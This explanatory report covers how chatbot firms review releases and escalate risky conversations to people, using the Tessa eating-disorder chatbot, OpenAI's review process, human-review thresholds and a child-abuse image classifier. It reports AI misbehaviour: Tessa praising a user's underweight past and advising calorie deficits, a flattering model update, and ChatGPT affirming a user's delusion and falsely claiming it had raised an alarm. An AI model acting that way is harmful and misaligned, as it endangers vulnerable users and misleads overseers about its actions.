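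Even Tessa's scripted replies went badly wrong. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one said it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. The reply called it awesome that she could recognize a moment of confidence and offered to help her feel that way more often. The reviewers replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral statements, and they found only a few minor errors in the next 26,305 lines of user comments. They had no written standard for a bad reply and relied on their own judgment, but they could rewrite the script themselves without the technology company's help or having to persuade a product manager.

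*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) compared the chatbot Tessa with a waiting list in a randomized trial. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, then put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added generative AI to all its products, according to Futurism. This allowed Tessa to write new replies that no psychologist had read.

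In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa suggested losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa down within 24 hours of receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

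NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would not have approved it. The head of Cass, Michiel Rauws, said the change was part of the contract. Either way, Cass could change the product without new approval from the people who had reviewed it. The old results were also of little use for the new version, because reviewers cannot assess replies a model has yet to write by reading a script.

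The two sides also disagreed about earlier warnings. In October 2022, another eating disorder specialist had complained that Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks over chips. Cass blamed the script, but the psychologist who had led the design team denied that her team wrote the line. Rauws also said there was a faulty generated answer in early 2023, which NEDA reported and Cass fixed. Thompson said she didn't know what he was referring to.

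### The advisers who opposed adult mode

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of outside specialists in mental health, child development and technology. The council's role is to "advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy interactions with AI, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). OpenAI adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

Hours later Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. He defended the plan by comparing it to R-rated films. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and would still respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis.

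According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, the council's members objected unanimously when OpenAI briefed them in January 2026. They warned that AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the members that it planned to go ahead.

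The worry about minors concerned OpenAI's system for guessing age, which had at times classified about 12% of them as adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so some 12 million could have passed as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports the company's reply that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

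OpenAI postponed the feature in early March to concentrate on other work, then put it on hold indefinitely later that month. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, says the company wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. That research would address one of the council's two main concerns. But staff and investors had also objected, and engineers had trouble keeping illegal scenarios out of the model's output. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests investors may have been decisive, because some saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) still reported no launch date.

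So the council got the delay it wanted, but it had no power to impose one. If the feature had been expected to bring in more revenue, or the engineering had gone better, the release might have gone ahead on schedule despite the same unanimous objection.

### What makes a review binding

A firm that wants review to be a release condition needs written pass criteria before anyone tests the model. Otherwise, the argument about what counts as failure will begin when the launch date is close and the favourable numbers are already in. Criteria can cover impressions, such as a sense that the model "felt off", as well as scores. For HH, OpenAI could have asked ten testers to talk with the old and new versions without knowing which was which, and its managers could have agreed in advance to hold the launch if seven or more found the new one more flattering.

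Someone must have the authority to block a release, and others should know who it is. In its account of the April 2025 release, OpenAI says only that "we" decided to launch. If a named person must approve each release, a chief executive who wants to overrule that person has to do so openly, and the firm can later ask why.

Reviewers have to repeat the review after every material change, including one made by a supplier. Tessa's reviewers would have needed a contract that required their consent before Cass changed how the chatbot produced its replies. Firms that build on another company's model face the same problem. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested chatbots in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each and found that one model, accessed through the same API, behaved in the opposite way two months later. A product built on that API could have passed its review and then changed without any action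 by its maker.

A written record of objections, each with a reply, would prevent disputes like the one between NEDA and Cass. It would also help reviewers who aren't sure how much influence they have. A study of ChatGPT users that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave safety researchers the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed. The idea was dropped for months, until reports emerged of how severely some users had been affected. If the product team had had to accept or reject the proposal in writing, the researchers would at least have had a clear answer.

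Reviewers' pay and jobs should not depend on the release. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An employee whose bonus depends on such a goal loses money by blocking a popular model. Fear of being fired can also discourage objections. In January 2026 OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed adult mode, after a colleague accused her of sex discrimination. TechSpot relays reports that her objections were not the reason. Even so, her firing might make other staff hesitate to object, and a rule that protects reviewers from retaliation would reassure them.

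The council members had careers elsewhere, which may have made it easier for them to object, but they had no power over the launch. Reviewers need both that independence and the power to stop a release. OpenAI's post of May 2, 2025 covers part of what a binding review requires.

| Feature of a binding review | What OpenAI's post contains |
|---|---|
| Written pass criteria | Behaviour problems can block a launch, but the post gives no pass mark for them |
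| A named person with power to block | Nobody named |
| Review after every material change | Explicit approval of the model's behaviour for each launch |
| Recorded objections | An account of the April objections after the event, but no promise to record later ones |
| Pay that does not depend on the release | Not mentioned |

### The case against a veto

OpenAI's managers had reasons to hesitate over testers' impressions in April 2025. An impression is hard to check because another tester may not share it, and engineers can't easily tell when they have fixed the problem. Impressions can also mislead. When outside testers tried ChatGPT's more humanlike voice mode in 2024, they thanked it more often than they thanked the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you" at the end. This seemed to warn of emotional attachment and prompted the study with MIT, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily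 for a month. Voice mode made no difference to their well-being. People who used ChatGPT most fared worst, whether they used voice or text.

Testers may also object to many changes that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI described one objection that proved right, but did not say how often its testers had objected to harmless updates. Suppose that 5 updates in 100 are harmful, and that testers object to 4 of those and to 19 of the 95 harmless ones. Only 4 of their 23 objections, or 17%, are then correct, so if a firm cancelled every update its testers objected to, most of the updates it cancelled would be harmless.

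An objection could delay the update for two weeks, rather than cancel it, while the firm builds a test for the suspected fault. With five major updates a year and 23 objections per 100 updates, this would happen about once a year. Two weeks would have been enough time to test HH by asking for its opinion of bad business ideas.

Delay does the most harm when the update protects people. In October 2025 OpenAI released the version of GPT-5 that clinicians had judged safer in sensitive conversations. Each week's delay would have kept more than a million users who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent on the earlier model. Reviewers should therefore compare a new version with the one people are already using rather than with an ideal. If testers disliked the new version's tone but it handled suicidal users much better, the firm could release it and fix the tone later. OpenAI has not reported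 any such benefit from HH that might have outweighed its flattery.

OpenAI concluded that it must be "critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing" and give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision. It didn't say that testers' impressions should always override metrics, and it still expects to discover some problems only when the public uses a model.

The metrics that favoured HH were also less objective than they looked. In the A/B test, users came back more often, which counted in HH's favour. But in March 2025, a month before the launch, OpenAI and MIT had reported that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or troubled people may talk to a chatbot more, but it gave OpenAI a reason to treat a rise in daily use as a possible warning.

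## How can a firm decide which conversations a person must see?

Even a binding review will miss some failures, and some users will be in danger whatever the chatbot writes. Once a product is public, the firm has to pick out the few conversations that a person should read. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) illustrates the scale with figures from social media. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

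### The escalation rule

A person should read a conversation when the harm this is likely to prevent outweighs the cost of staff time plus the harm the review itself may cause, or when psL > c + w. Here p is the probability that the conversation is a true emergency, L is the average loss from such an emergency if nobody acts, and s is the share of that loss a reviewer can prevent in time. The cost of staff time is c, and w is the expected harm from a wrong intervention, such as a police visit to a user who was only writing a crime novel.

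If the firm leaves the conversation alone, the expected loss is p × L. If it escalates, the expected loss is p × L × (1 − s) + c + w. Escalation is therefore the better choice when

p × L × s > c + w.

Dividing both sides by L × s gives the threshold, so the firm should escalate when p is above (c + w) ÷ (L × s).

Some invented figures show how low the threshold can be. Suppose that one emergency in 100 ends in a death if nobody acts, and that the firm values preventing a death at $10 million and ignores all other losses. L is then $100,000. If a reviewer can prevent a tenth of that loss, reviewing a true emergency is worth $10,000. A ten-minute review at $60 an hour costs $10. If one review in 50 leads to a wrong intervention that does $500 of harm, the average cost of a review rises by another $10. The threshold is $20 ÷ $10,000, or 0.2%, so a person should read any conversation with more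 than a one-in-500 chance of being an emergency.

The threshold depends on how the firm intervenes as well as on the danger. If each wrong intervention did $10,000 of harm instead of $500, the threshold would rise to 2.1%. A firm whose reviewers have gentle options can therefore justify reviewing many more conversations than one whose only option is to call the police.

Slow reviewers raise the threshold too. If they usually act too late and prevent only 1% of the loss, the threshold rises to 2%, and the firm should read fewer conversations. The arithmetic is right, but the firm decides how many reviewers it hires and whether they work at night. It should therefore work out what a faster team would achieve before using this result to justify reading fewer cases.

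### Where the rule comes from

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out an early version of such a rule for machines that read printed characters. These machines could reject a character instead of guessing, and Chow showed that they should do so when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the loss from a rejection.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that this "reject option" assigns the same penalty to every rejected case, however accurate the person who then decides it. Their alternative, learning to defer, takes that person's errors into account. Suppose a model is poor at recognizing melanomas that lack pigment. A reject option would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's guess. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent when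 the person's expected error is the same on every case. In the escalation rule, s accounts for reviewers' errors, since it is small wherever reviewers are unlikely to help.

Mozannar and Sontag developed another early method in 2020. Like the method of Madras and colleagues, it trains the model together with the rule for when to defer to a person. Neither method accounts for a queue, so a firm with a fixed number of reviewers also has to consider that each case it sends them delays the others.

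### A million conversations a day

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, 100 of which are emergencies. A classifier that flags 90% of emergencies and 0.5% of harmless conversations would catch 90 emergencies and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Only 1.8% of the 5,090 conversations it flagged would be emergencies. Reading all the flagged conversations, at ten minutes each, would take 848 hours a day, or 106 eight-hour shifts.

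A classifier with these error rates would do well in most tests. Its precision is low here because emergencies are rare, and would be much higher on traffic where they were common.

| Emergencies among all conversations | True flags per million | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
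| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all conversations are harmless in every row. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about monitoring AI agents that write software, where a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. A firm therefore can't base the number of reviewers it hires on the precision measured on a test set in which perhaps half the cases are real.

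A second filter can reduce the number of conversations that people must read. If a slower, more thorough model rechecked the 5,090 flagged conversations, keeping 95% of the true emergencies and dropping 90% of the false alarms, about 585 would remain. Reviewers would need 12 shifts to read them instead of 106.

| Group of conversations | Number | Emergencies among them | Rate | Shifts needed to read them all |
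|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flagged | 994,910 | 10 | about 1 in 100,000 | 20,727 |
| Flagged, then dropped by the second filter | 4,504 | 4.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 94 |
| Sent to a person | 585 | 85.5 | 1 in 7 | 12 |

Reviewers never see 14.5 of the 100 emergencies, because the classifier misses ten and the second filter drops another 4.5. With the threshold of one in 500 from the invented figures above, the firm is right to drop the middle group even if it has plenty of reviewers, since only one case in 1,000 there is a real emergency. But if reviewers could prevent half of the loss instead of a tenth, the threshold would be one in 2,500, and the firm should hire people to read all 4,504 conversations in that group.

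OpenAI has a filter of this kind called Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that such a model is too slow and expensive to run on everything, so smaller and faster classifiers choose what it assesses. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% on a strict test that counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference labels for several policies at once. That score can't be compared directly with the 95% and 90% in the example, but it suggests that a firm should measure its second filter's performance before relying on it. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still beat the public versions of its reasoning model, so a firm's own past reviews are valuable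 training material.

The example optimistically assumes that the second filter can tell apart conversations that the classifier could not. If both react to the same words, the filter will often keep the classifier's false alarms. If it drops only half of them, about 2,585 cases remain, which would take 54 shifts to review.

When a firm runs two filters in a row, it loses any true case that either one misses. It can instead run two detectors side by side and flag whatever either one catches. If each catches 70% of true cases and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%, while requiring both to agree would catch only 49%. For an image generator, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports the share of forbidden images caught by a check on the finished image, the share caught by a check on the user's request, and the share that only the request check caught. A firm needs that last figure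 to judge whether a second detector is worth its false alarms.

At 100 million conversations a day, the same system would send people 58,500 cases, enough work for about 1,220 shifts. That would require a large department, but it is possible for a company with a billion users.

### When there are too few reviewers

If reviewers can't get through every case above the threshold, the firm should start with the cases where a minute of review prevents the most harm. It can do this by ranking cases by p × L × s divided by the minutes a review takes.

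Suppose two cases each have a loss L of $100,000 and take ten minutes to review. The first is 60% likely to be an emergency, but the user has logged out and left no contact details, so a reviewer could prevent perhaps 1% of the loss. Reviewing it would prevent $60 of harm per minute. The second is only 10% likely to be an emergency, but the user is still writing and a reviewer could prevent 30% of the loss, or $300 per minute. The reviewer should therefore open the second case first. If that case took an hour to review, the value would fall to $50 per minute, and the first case should take priority.

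Many tools rank by probability alone. Google's Content Safety API, for example, gives each image a review priority that rises with the likelihood that it shows abuse, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ranking by the risk of error with ranking by a formula that also counted severity and how easily a reviewer could correct the error. The test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and only 144 could be reviewed. The two rankings found about the same number of wrong answers, but only about 43 of the errors found by ranking on risk could be corrected from the evidence at hand, compared with 102 for the fuller formula.

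The fuller formula left more of the severe errors unreviewed because they tended to be hard to fix, a drawback that matters more for people in crisis. Park and colleagues scored severity from 1 to 3, but their scores for ease of correction varied by a factor of eleven, so ease of correction largely decided the order. A firm that ranks crises on a similar scale could fill its reviewers' day with easy, minor cases. L has to reflect that a suicide is much more than three times as serious as a bad diet tip.

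The length of the review queue also matters. According to Lykouris and Weng, content moderation software usually relies on two fixed thresholds. It removes posts that score above the higher one, leaves up those below the lower one and sends the rest to people. The queue then overflows on busy days, and on quiet days reviewers sit idle while the software makes mistakes they could have caught. Lykouris and Weng's method instead adds a post to the queue only if the loss that a review could avoid is greater than the loss from delaying other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this did substantially better than methods that ignored the queue.

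*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models whose answers an expert can check. The threshold for review depends on the backlog, so a model must be less reliable to justify a review when the experts are busy. On medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made a large difference when experts worked more slowly than cases could arrive, and none when they could clear each case before the next arrived. The method assumes that experts never make mistakes and that every waiting case carries the same penalty per unit of time, neither of which is true of a crisis team.

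Sending reviewers more cases than they can handle may reduce the number of dangers they catch. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable up to a set number of cases and then misses more and more. Beyond that limit, each false alarm makes the reviewer more likely to miss the next real danger.

A threshold that rises with the queue is a problem when lives are at stake, because a message that a person would usually see might go unreviewed on a busy day. For the most dangerous cases, I think the firm should keep the threshold fixed and call in more staff when the queue grows. It can let the threshold rise for cases that can wait.

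### Levels of urgency

To decide which cases can wait, a firm needs to know how bad the harm would be, how soon it might happen and whether anyone could undo it. The firm could then sort cases into levels such as these.

| Level | Example | Reason | When a person should look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A user writes that he has taken an overdose | He could die within hours | Within minutes, day or night |
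| Urgent | A user has chosen a method of suicide and a date next week | Death is irreversible, but there is some time | The same day |
| Building | A user has barely slept for days and believes he has a mission | The harm grows slowly and he may recover from it | Within two days |
| Pattern | The chatbot often praises very strict diets | Each reply does limited harm, but many people get one | Weekly, many conversations together |

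The levels correct a weakness in ranking by harm prevented per minute, which ignores deadlines. Suppose a reviewer can take one case today and one tomorrow. A user with a growing delusion may have the higher score, but a review tomorrow would help him nearly as much as one today. A review tomorrow would be too late for a user who plans to kill himself tonight, so the reviewer should see him first. Lykouris and Weng include a simple form of deadline in their model by giving each type of post a lifetime, after which a review is useless.

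In child protection, OpenAI already treats cases differently depending on how immediate the danger is. It reports abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. If there is evidence that the abuse is ongoing, its staff investigate further and send extra reports for priority handling, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*.

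Cases also differ in why the software is uncertain, which affects who should review them. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a content moderation model that can label a case as lacking evidence, for instance because a video frame is unclear, or as not covered by the policy. Cases that lack evidence go to a senior reviewer, while those the policy doesn't cover prompt the firm to revise its guidelines or retrain the model. A chatbot conversation in which the user may be joking about an overdose needs an experienced reviewer soon. When a user asks the chatbot to play her dead husband, the firm may find that it has no rule for such requests, and another quick decision by a reviewer would not provide one.

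### Warning signs spread over several conversations

A classifier that scores each conversation separately can miss a danger that is clear from the conversations together. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in an emergency, and a weak sign, such as giving away possessions, is ten times as common among those users as among others. One such sign raises the probability of an emergency to about one in 1,000, which is below a human review threshold of one in 500. A different sign of the same strength in the next conversation raises it to about one in 100, and a third raises it to about one in 11. A classifier that scored the three conversations separately would send none of them to a person.

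This calculation multiplies the odds by ten each time, which is valid only if the signs are independent. A user with a dark sense of humour may make the same joke in three conversations, and the repetition adds little evidence. The firm therefore has to test a combined score on real histories instead of adding up flags.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which carry such evidence forward in short notes about earlier warning signs. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern, at present suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary and how far back it should look. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because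 a false note about a suicide plan could affect every later conversation until the note expires.

OpenAI says the summaries help ChatGPT calm a conversation down, withhold dangerous details and point the user to help, but its description does not mention sending the case to a person. The summaries could also be used to decide which conversations a person reviews. OpenAI's own tools flagged message after message in the conversation that misled Allan Brooks, so even a count of flags per account might have brought his case to a reviewer within days. But keeping summaries of people's worst moments intrudes on their privacy.

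### Lower thresholds for likely minors

A firm has good reasons to escalate sooner when the user is probably a child. The loss is greater, and a reviewer may be able to prevent more of it because a parent is often close by. The firm can use the rule to work out how much greater the stakes must be to justify escalating sooner by a given amount.

Suppose that 100,000 of the million daily conversations come from likely minors and that ten of those are emergencies. The firm lowers the threshold for flagging conversations in this group, which raises recall from 90% to 95% and doubles the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 1%. Before any second filter, reviewers get about 500 more cases a day and find one more emergency every two days, so about one in 1,000 of the extra cases is real. This is below the one in 500 that makes review worthwhile for adults, but the extra reviews are worthwhile if the harm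 that a review can prevent is at least twice as large for a child.

The firm usually has to guess users' ages, so a strict division between adults and minors would give some children the adult threshold for human review. It is better to lower the threshold gradually as the estimated probability that the user is a minor rises. Some children are in danger from their parents, so the expected harm of a wrong intervention can be higher for them. A low threshold for reading a conversation should therefore not become a low threshold for notifying the family.

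### Reading what the classifier did not flag

A firm can measure its classifier's precision by reviewing flagged cases, but it can't measure recall that way. It could calculate the 90% recall in the example only if it knew about the ten emergencies that the classifier missed.

The missing information also distorts later versions of the classifier. Lykouris and Weng point out that the software learns only from labels on the posts it sends to people. Saketos and colleagues describe how this can lock in a mistake. If a system overestimates early on how well it handles some type of case, it stops sending such cases to experts and no longer gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their method assumes the worst plausible accuracy for any type with few reviews, so that unfamiliar cases go to people more often. Lykouris and Weng let some posts into the queue only so that the system can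 learn from them, but never more than one at a time.

An audit sample serves the same purpose, but a purely random one is very inefficient when emergencies are this rare. In the example, one in 100,000 unflagged conversations is a missed emergency, so staff who read 1,000 of them a day would find one about every 100 days. At ten minutes per conversation, the reading would take 21 shifts a day, more than the whole queue of flagged cases requires.

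Most of the sample should come from places where misses are likely. One in 1,000 of the cases that the second filter dropped is a real emergency, so reading 500 of them a day turns up about one every two days. Suppose also that 20,000 conversations scored just below the classifier's threshold, including six of the ten missed emergencies. Reading 1,000 of these a day would find about two a week. Because the firm reads one in 20 of these conversations, it multiplies the number of misses it finds by 20 to estimate the total among them.

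The firm should still read a random sample of the remaining conversations, since a classifier can give a very low score to something it has never seen, such as the private colour code in which one Ash user wrote about self-harm. Whenever a complaint, lawsuit or news report reveals an emergency, staff can also check whether the classifier flagged the conversation and, if not, what score it gave. Brooks's letters to the support desk would have allowed such a check.

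### Why the chatbot's own confidence is a poor trigger

A chatbot that escalates only when its confidence is low can miss dangerous conversations, because its confidence concerns the answer, whereas p in the escalation rule concerns the danger to the user. For example, it can give the correct height of a bridge with high confidence to a user who is asking because she intends to jump.

Asking the chatbot how likely the user is to be in danger avoids that confusion, but the number it gives may be wrong. A score is calibrated if, among cases scored 2%, about 2 in 100 turn out to be real. Bachar and colleagues report that earlier studies consistently found language models' stated confidence to be poorly calibrated and very sensitive to how the question is asked. When they had models reason step by step about whether content broke the rules, the models became more confident and their calibration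 got worse. Generating several answers and checking whether they agree can help, but Saketos and colleagues note that a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) calculates the cost of overconfidence in an AI agent that can either act or ask a person. The agent should act only if its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of a wrong action, is less than the cost of asking. If asking costs $20 and a wrong action costs $1,000, it should be more than 98% sure before acting. An agent that overestimates its chance of being right by five percentage points will act when that chance is only 93%. Its expected loss is then $70, compared with $20 for asking.

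The chatbot is also unreliable at flagging the conversations that matter most. If it has spent three weeks agreeing with a user's delusion, it is working from the same distorted conversation as the user. ChatGPT assured Brooks that it had raised an alarm about him when it had not.

A firm can train a separate classifier on what reviewers later found, and this classifier doesn't have to continue the conversation or please the user. The chatbot's confidence can be one of its inputs. Bachar and colleagues combined models' stated confidence with other signals, such as how evenly the model's probabilities were spread over the possible answers, and trained a small program to predict when the model was wrong. The combination worked better than any single signal they tested. The firm still has to check the classifier's estimates against real cases, and at a threshold of one in 500 it needs thousands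 of reviewed conversations to distinguish a true rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%.

### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

The best-documented system of this kind deals with images. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material and published a model card, which describes how the model was built and how well it performs. ROOST, which makes free safety tools, calls it the first model card for such a classifier in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST's review software, Coop, works with the classifier.

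Companies detect known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of material that someone has already verified. The classifier is for new images, which have no fingerprint on file. OpenAI trained and tested it with help from NCMEC, and gives it free to organizations that apply and are approved. These organizations must have a way for people to review the flagged images and report abuse.

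In a test on images uploaded by users, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If 52 flags now contain as many true cases as 100 did before, each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that precision roughly doubled. Reviewers would have about half as many images to check. But the test compares the classifier only with the older tool, so it doesn't count abusive images that both miss.

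Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and each reported a different measure. At fal, which runs image and video models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. That is far above the 1.8% in the worked example, partly because it leaves out the less certain flags. The video company invideo AI said that one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases in which drawings or animations sexualized children. SafetyKit's figure is recall and fal's is precision, so they don't show which company got better results.

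Detection rates differed widely by race, which the average does not show. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, against 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups. For every 1,000 abusive images in each group, it would miss 387 tagged as Black and between 97 and 155 in the other groups. If the test images resemble real ones, the signal is two and a half to four times as likely to miss abuse of Black children as abuse of other children.

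Reordering the review queue can't fix this, because the missed images never enter it. OpenAI would have to find the cause, which may be partly in training data it gets from others. In the meantime, a firm that adopts the classifier could lower the threshold and use some of the saved review time to check the additional flagged images. This would catch more images from every group but also produce more false alarms. The firm could also draw part of its audit sample from images that seem to show Black children, as far as the law allows staff to handle them.

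According to ROOST, the model card also reports weaker results for images of the youngest children and warns that nobody has yet tested the classifier on video. It also explains that precision on real traffic can differ greatly from precision on a test set because of prevalence, as in the table above. Tech Policy Press's *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* had argued that without such figures, safety teams set their thresholds wrongly and send reviewers to the wrong cases.

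Crisis conversations are harder to classify than images of child abuse. A sentence about suicide can be a plan, a memory or a song lyric, while an image either shows abuse or doesn't, even if reviewers sometimes struggle to tell. A firm should therefore expect a chat classifier to have lower precision at the same recall, and it has at least as much reason to publish recall by age, language and group.

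### Putting a price on a death

Many people will object to the $10 million in the first example. A company cannot treat a death as a cost to weigh against ten minutes of wages, and writing down such a figure may make it look as if the company has decided whose life is worth saving.

The usual reply is that any threshold implies a price for preventing a death, whether or not anyone writes it down. If a firm keeps the other figures from the example but escalates only conversations that are at least 2% likely to be emergencies, it values preventing a death at $1 million. If it reviews nothing, even conversations that are certain to be emergencies, it acts as if preventing a death were worth less than $20,000. Governments set such values openly. The US Department of Transportation has long used a value for preventing a death, in recent years more than $10 million, to decide whether a safety rule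 is worth its cost.

I find the reply convincing, but whether a price is acceptable still depends largely on whose losses the firm counts. Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work for the advertising technology company Zefr, priced a moderation error by the business the firm would lose when customers left. On that basis, an error cost only about one and a half times as much as a review. This may be a sensible way to protect advertisers, but a firm that priced suicides by lost subscriptions would review almost nothing, because most of the harm falls on people who are not its customers.

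People who dislike the dollar figure can consider the amount of work instead. In the example, reading the cases that the second filter dropped would take about 1,000 reviews, or 21 shifts, for each additional emergency found. A firm's managers, its clinical advisers and the families of past victims can judge whether that is worth doing more easily than they can judge a threshold of 0.2%.

None of these figures will be exact. The share of harm that a reviewer can prevent is probably the hardest to estimate, and a tenfold error in it changes the threshold tenfold. A firm can guard against the worst consequences of such errors by promising that a person will read certain conversations regardless of the calculation, such as those in which a user says they have already taken an overdose. This takes little reviewer time when the cases are rare. If there were 20 in a million conversations, reading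 them all would take three hours and twenty minutes a day.

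## What happens after a conversation is escalated?

A reviewer who opens an escalated conversation can dismiss it, restrict or close the account, or tell someone outside the company. The reviewer's options depend on the kind of danger. OpenAI treats users who threaten other people very differently from users who may kill themselves.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes this process in unusual detail. After the software flags an account or conversation, trained staff review it along with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They may drop the case, ban the user or ask for a closer look. A small share of cases get an in-depth investigation, where staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. Banned users can appeal.

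| Danger | Whom OpenAI may tell | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Violence against others | Police | The risk is imminent and credible |
| Suicide or self-harm by an adult | A trusted contact, under a feature announced in April 2026 | The user has named one |
| Suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder in a teenager | Parents | They have linked their account to the teenager's |
| Child sexual abuse | NCMEC, the US clearing house | OpenAI finds abuse material |

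Child sexual abuse produces by far the most reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to NCMEC from January to June 2026. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, so reviewers mainly have to decide what an image shows. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI now responds in stages to users who only try to find such material. ChatGPT warns them and points them to help, and OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to a longer pause, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

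With threats of violence, the company has to decide for itself when to go to the police.

### OpenAI's criteria for telling the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it "may" refer a case to law enforcement if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI used firmer language, writing that "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

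The post also describes more flexible criteria, under which staff can now find such a risk even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a time. This matters because a man planning a school shooting might ask ChatGPT about past shootings for weeks without naming the school or the date. Reviewers who required all three details would not find a risk, however worrying the rest of the conversation was.

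A later post, on October 30, 2026, kept the test of imminent and credible risk but added steps that don't involve the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user fixates on violence or on seriously harming someone. If it ends several chats for this reason, OpenAI may pause the account. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and the company is working on alerts for pauses too.

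These steps do less harm than a police visit when the software is wrong, so OpenAI can use them on weaker evidence. They may also be less effective, because ending a chat doesn't alert anyone that the user is dangerous, and he can continue elsewhere.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user in Canada over violent content, and reviewers read the conversations. According to the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed the case, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

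OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision not to refer the account in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that reviewers had considered a referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. She added that OpenAI would refer the account under the criteria it was using by February 26, the date of her letter.

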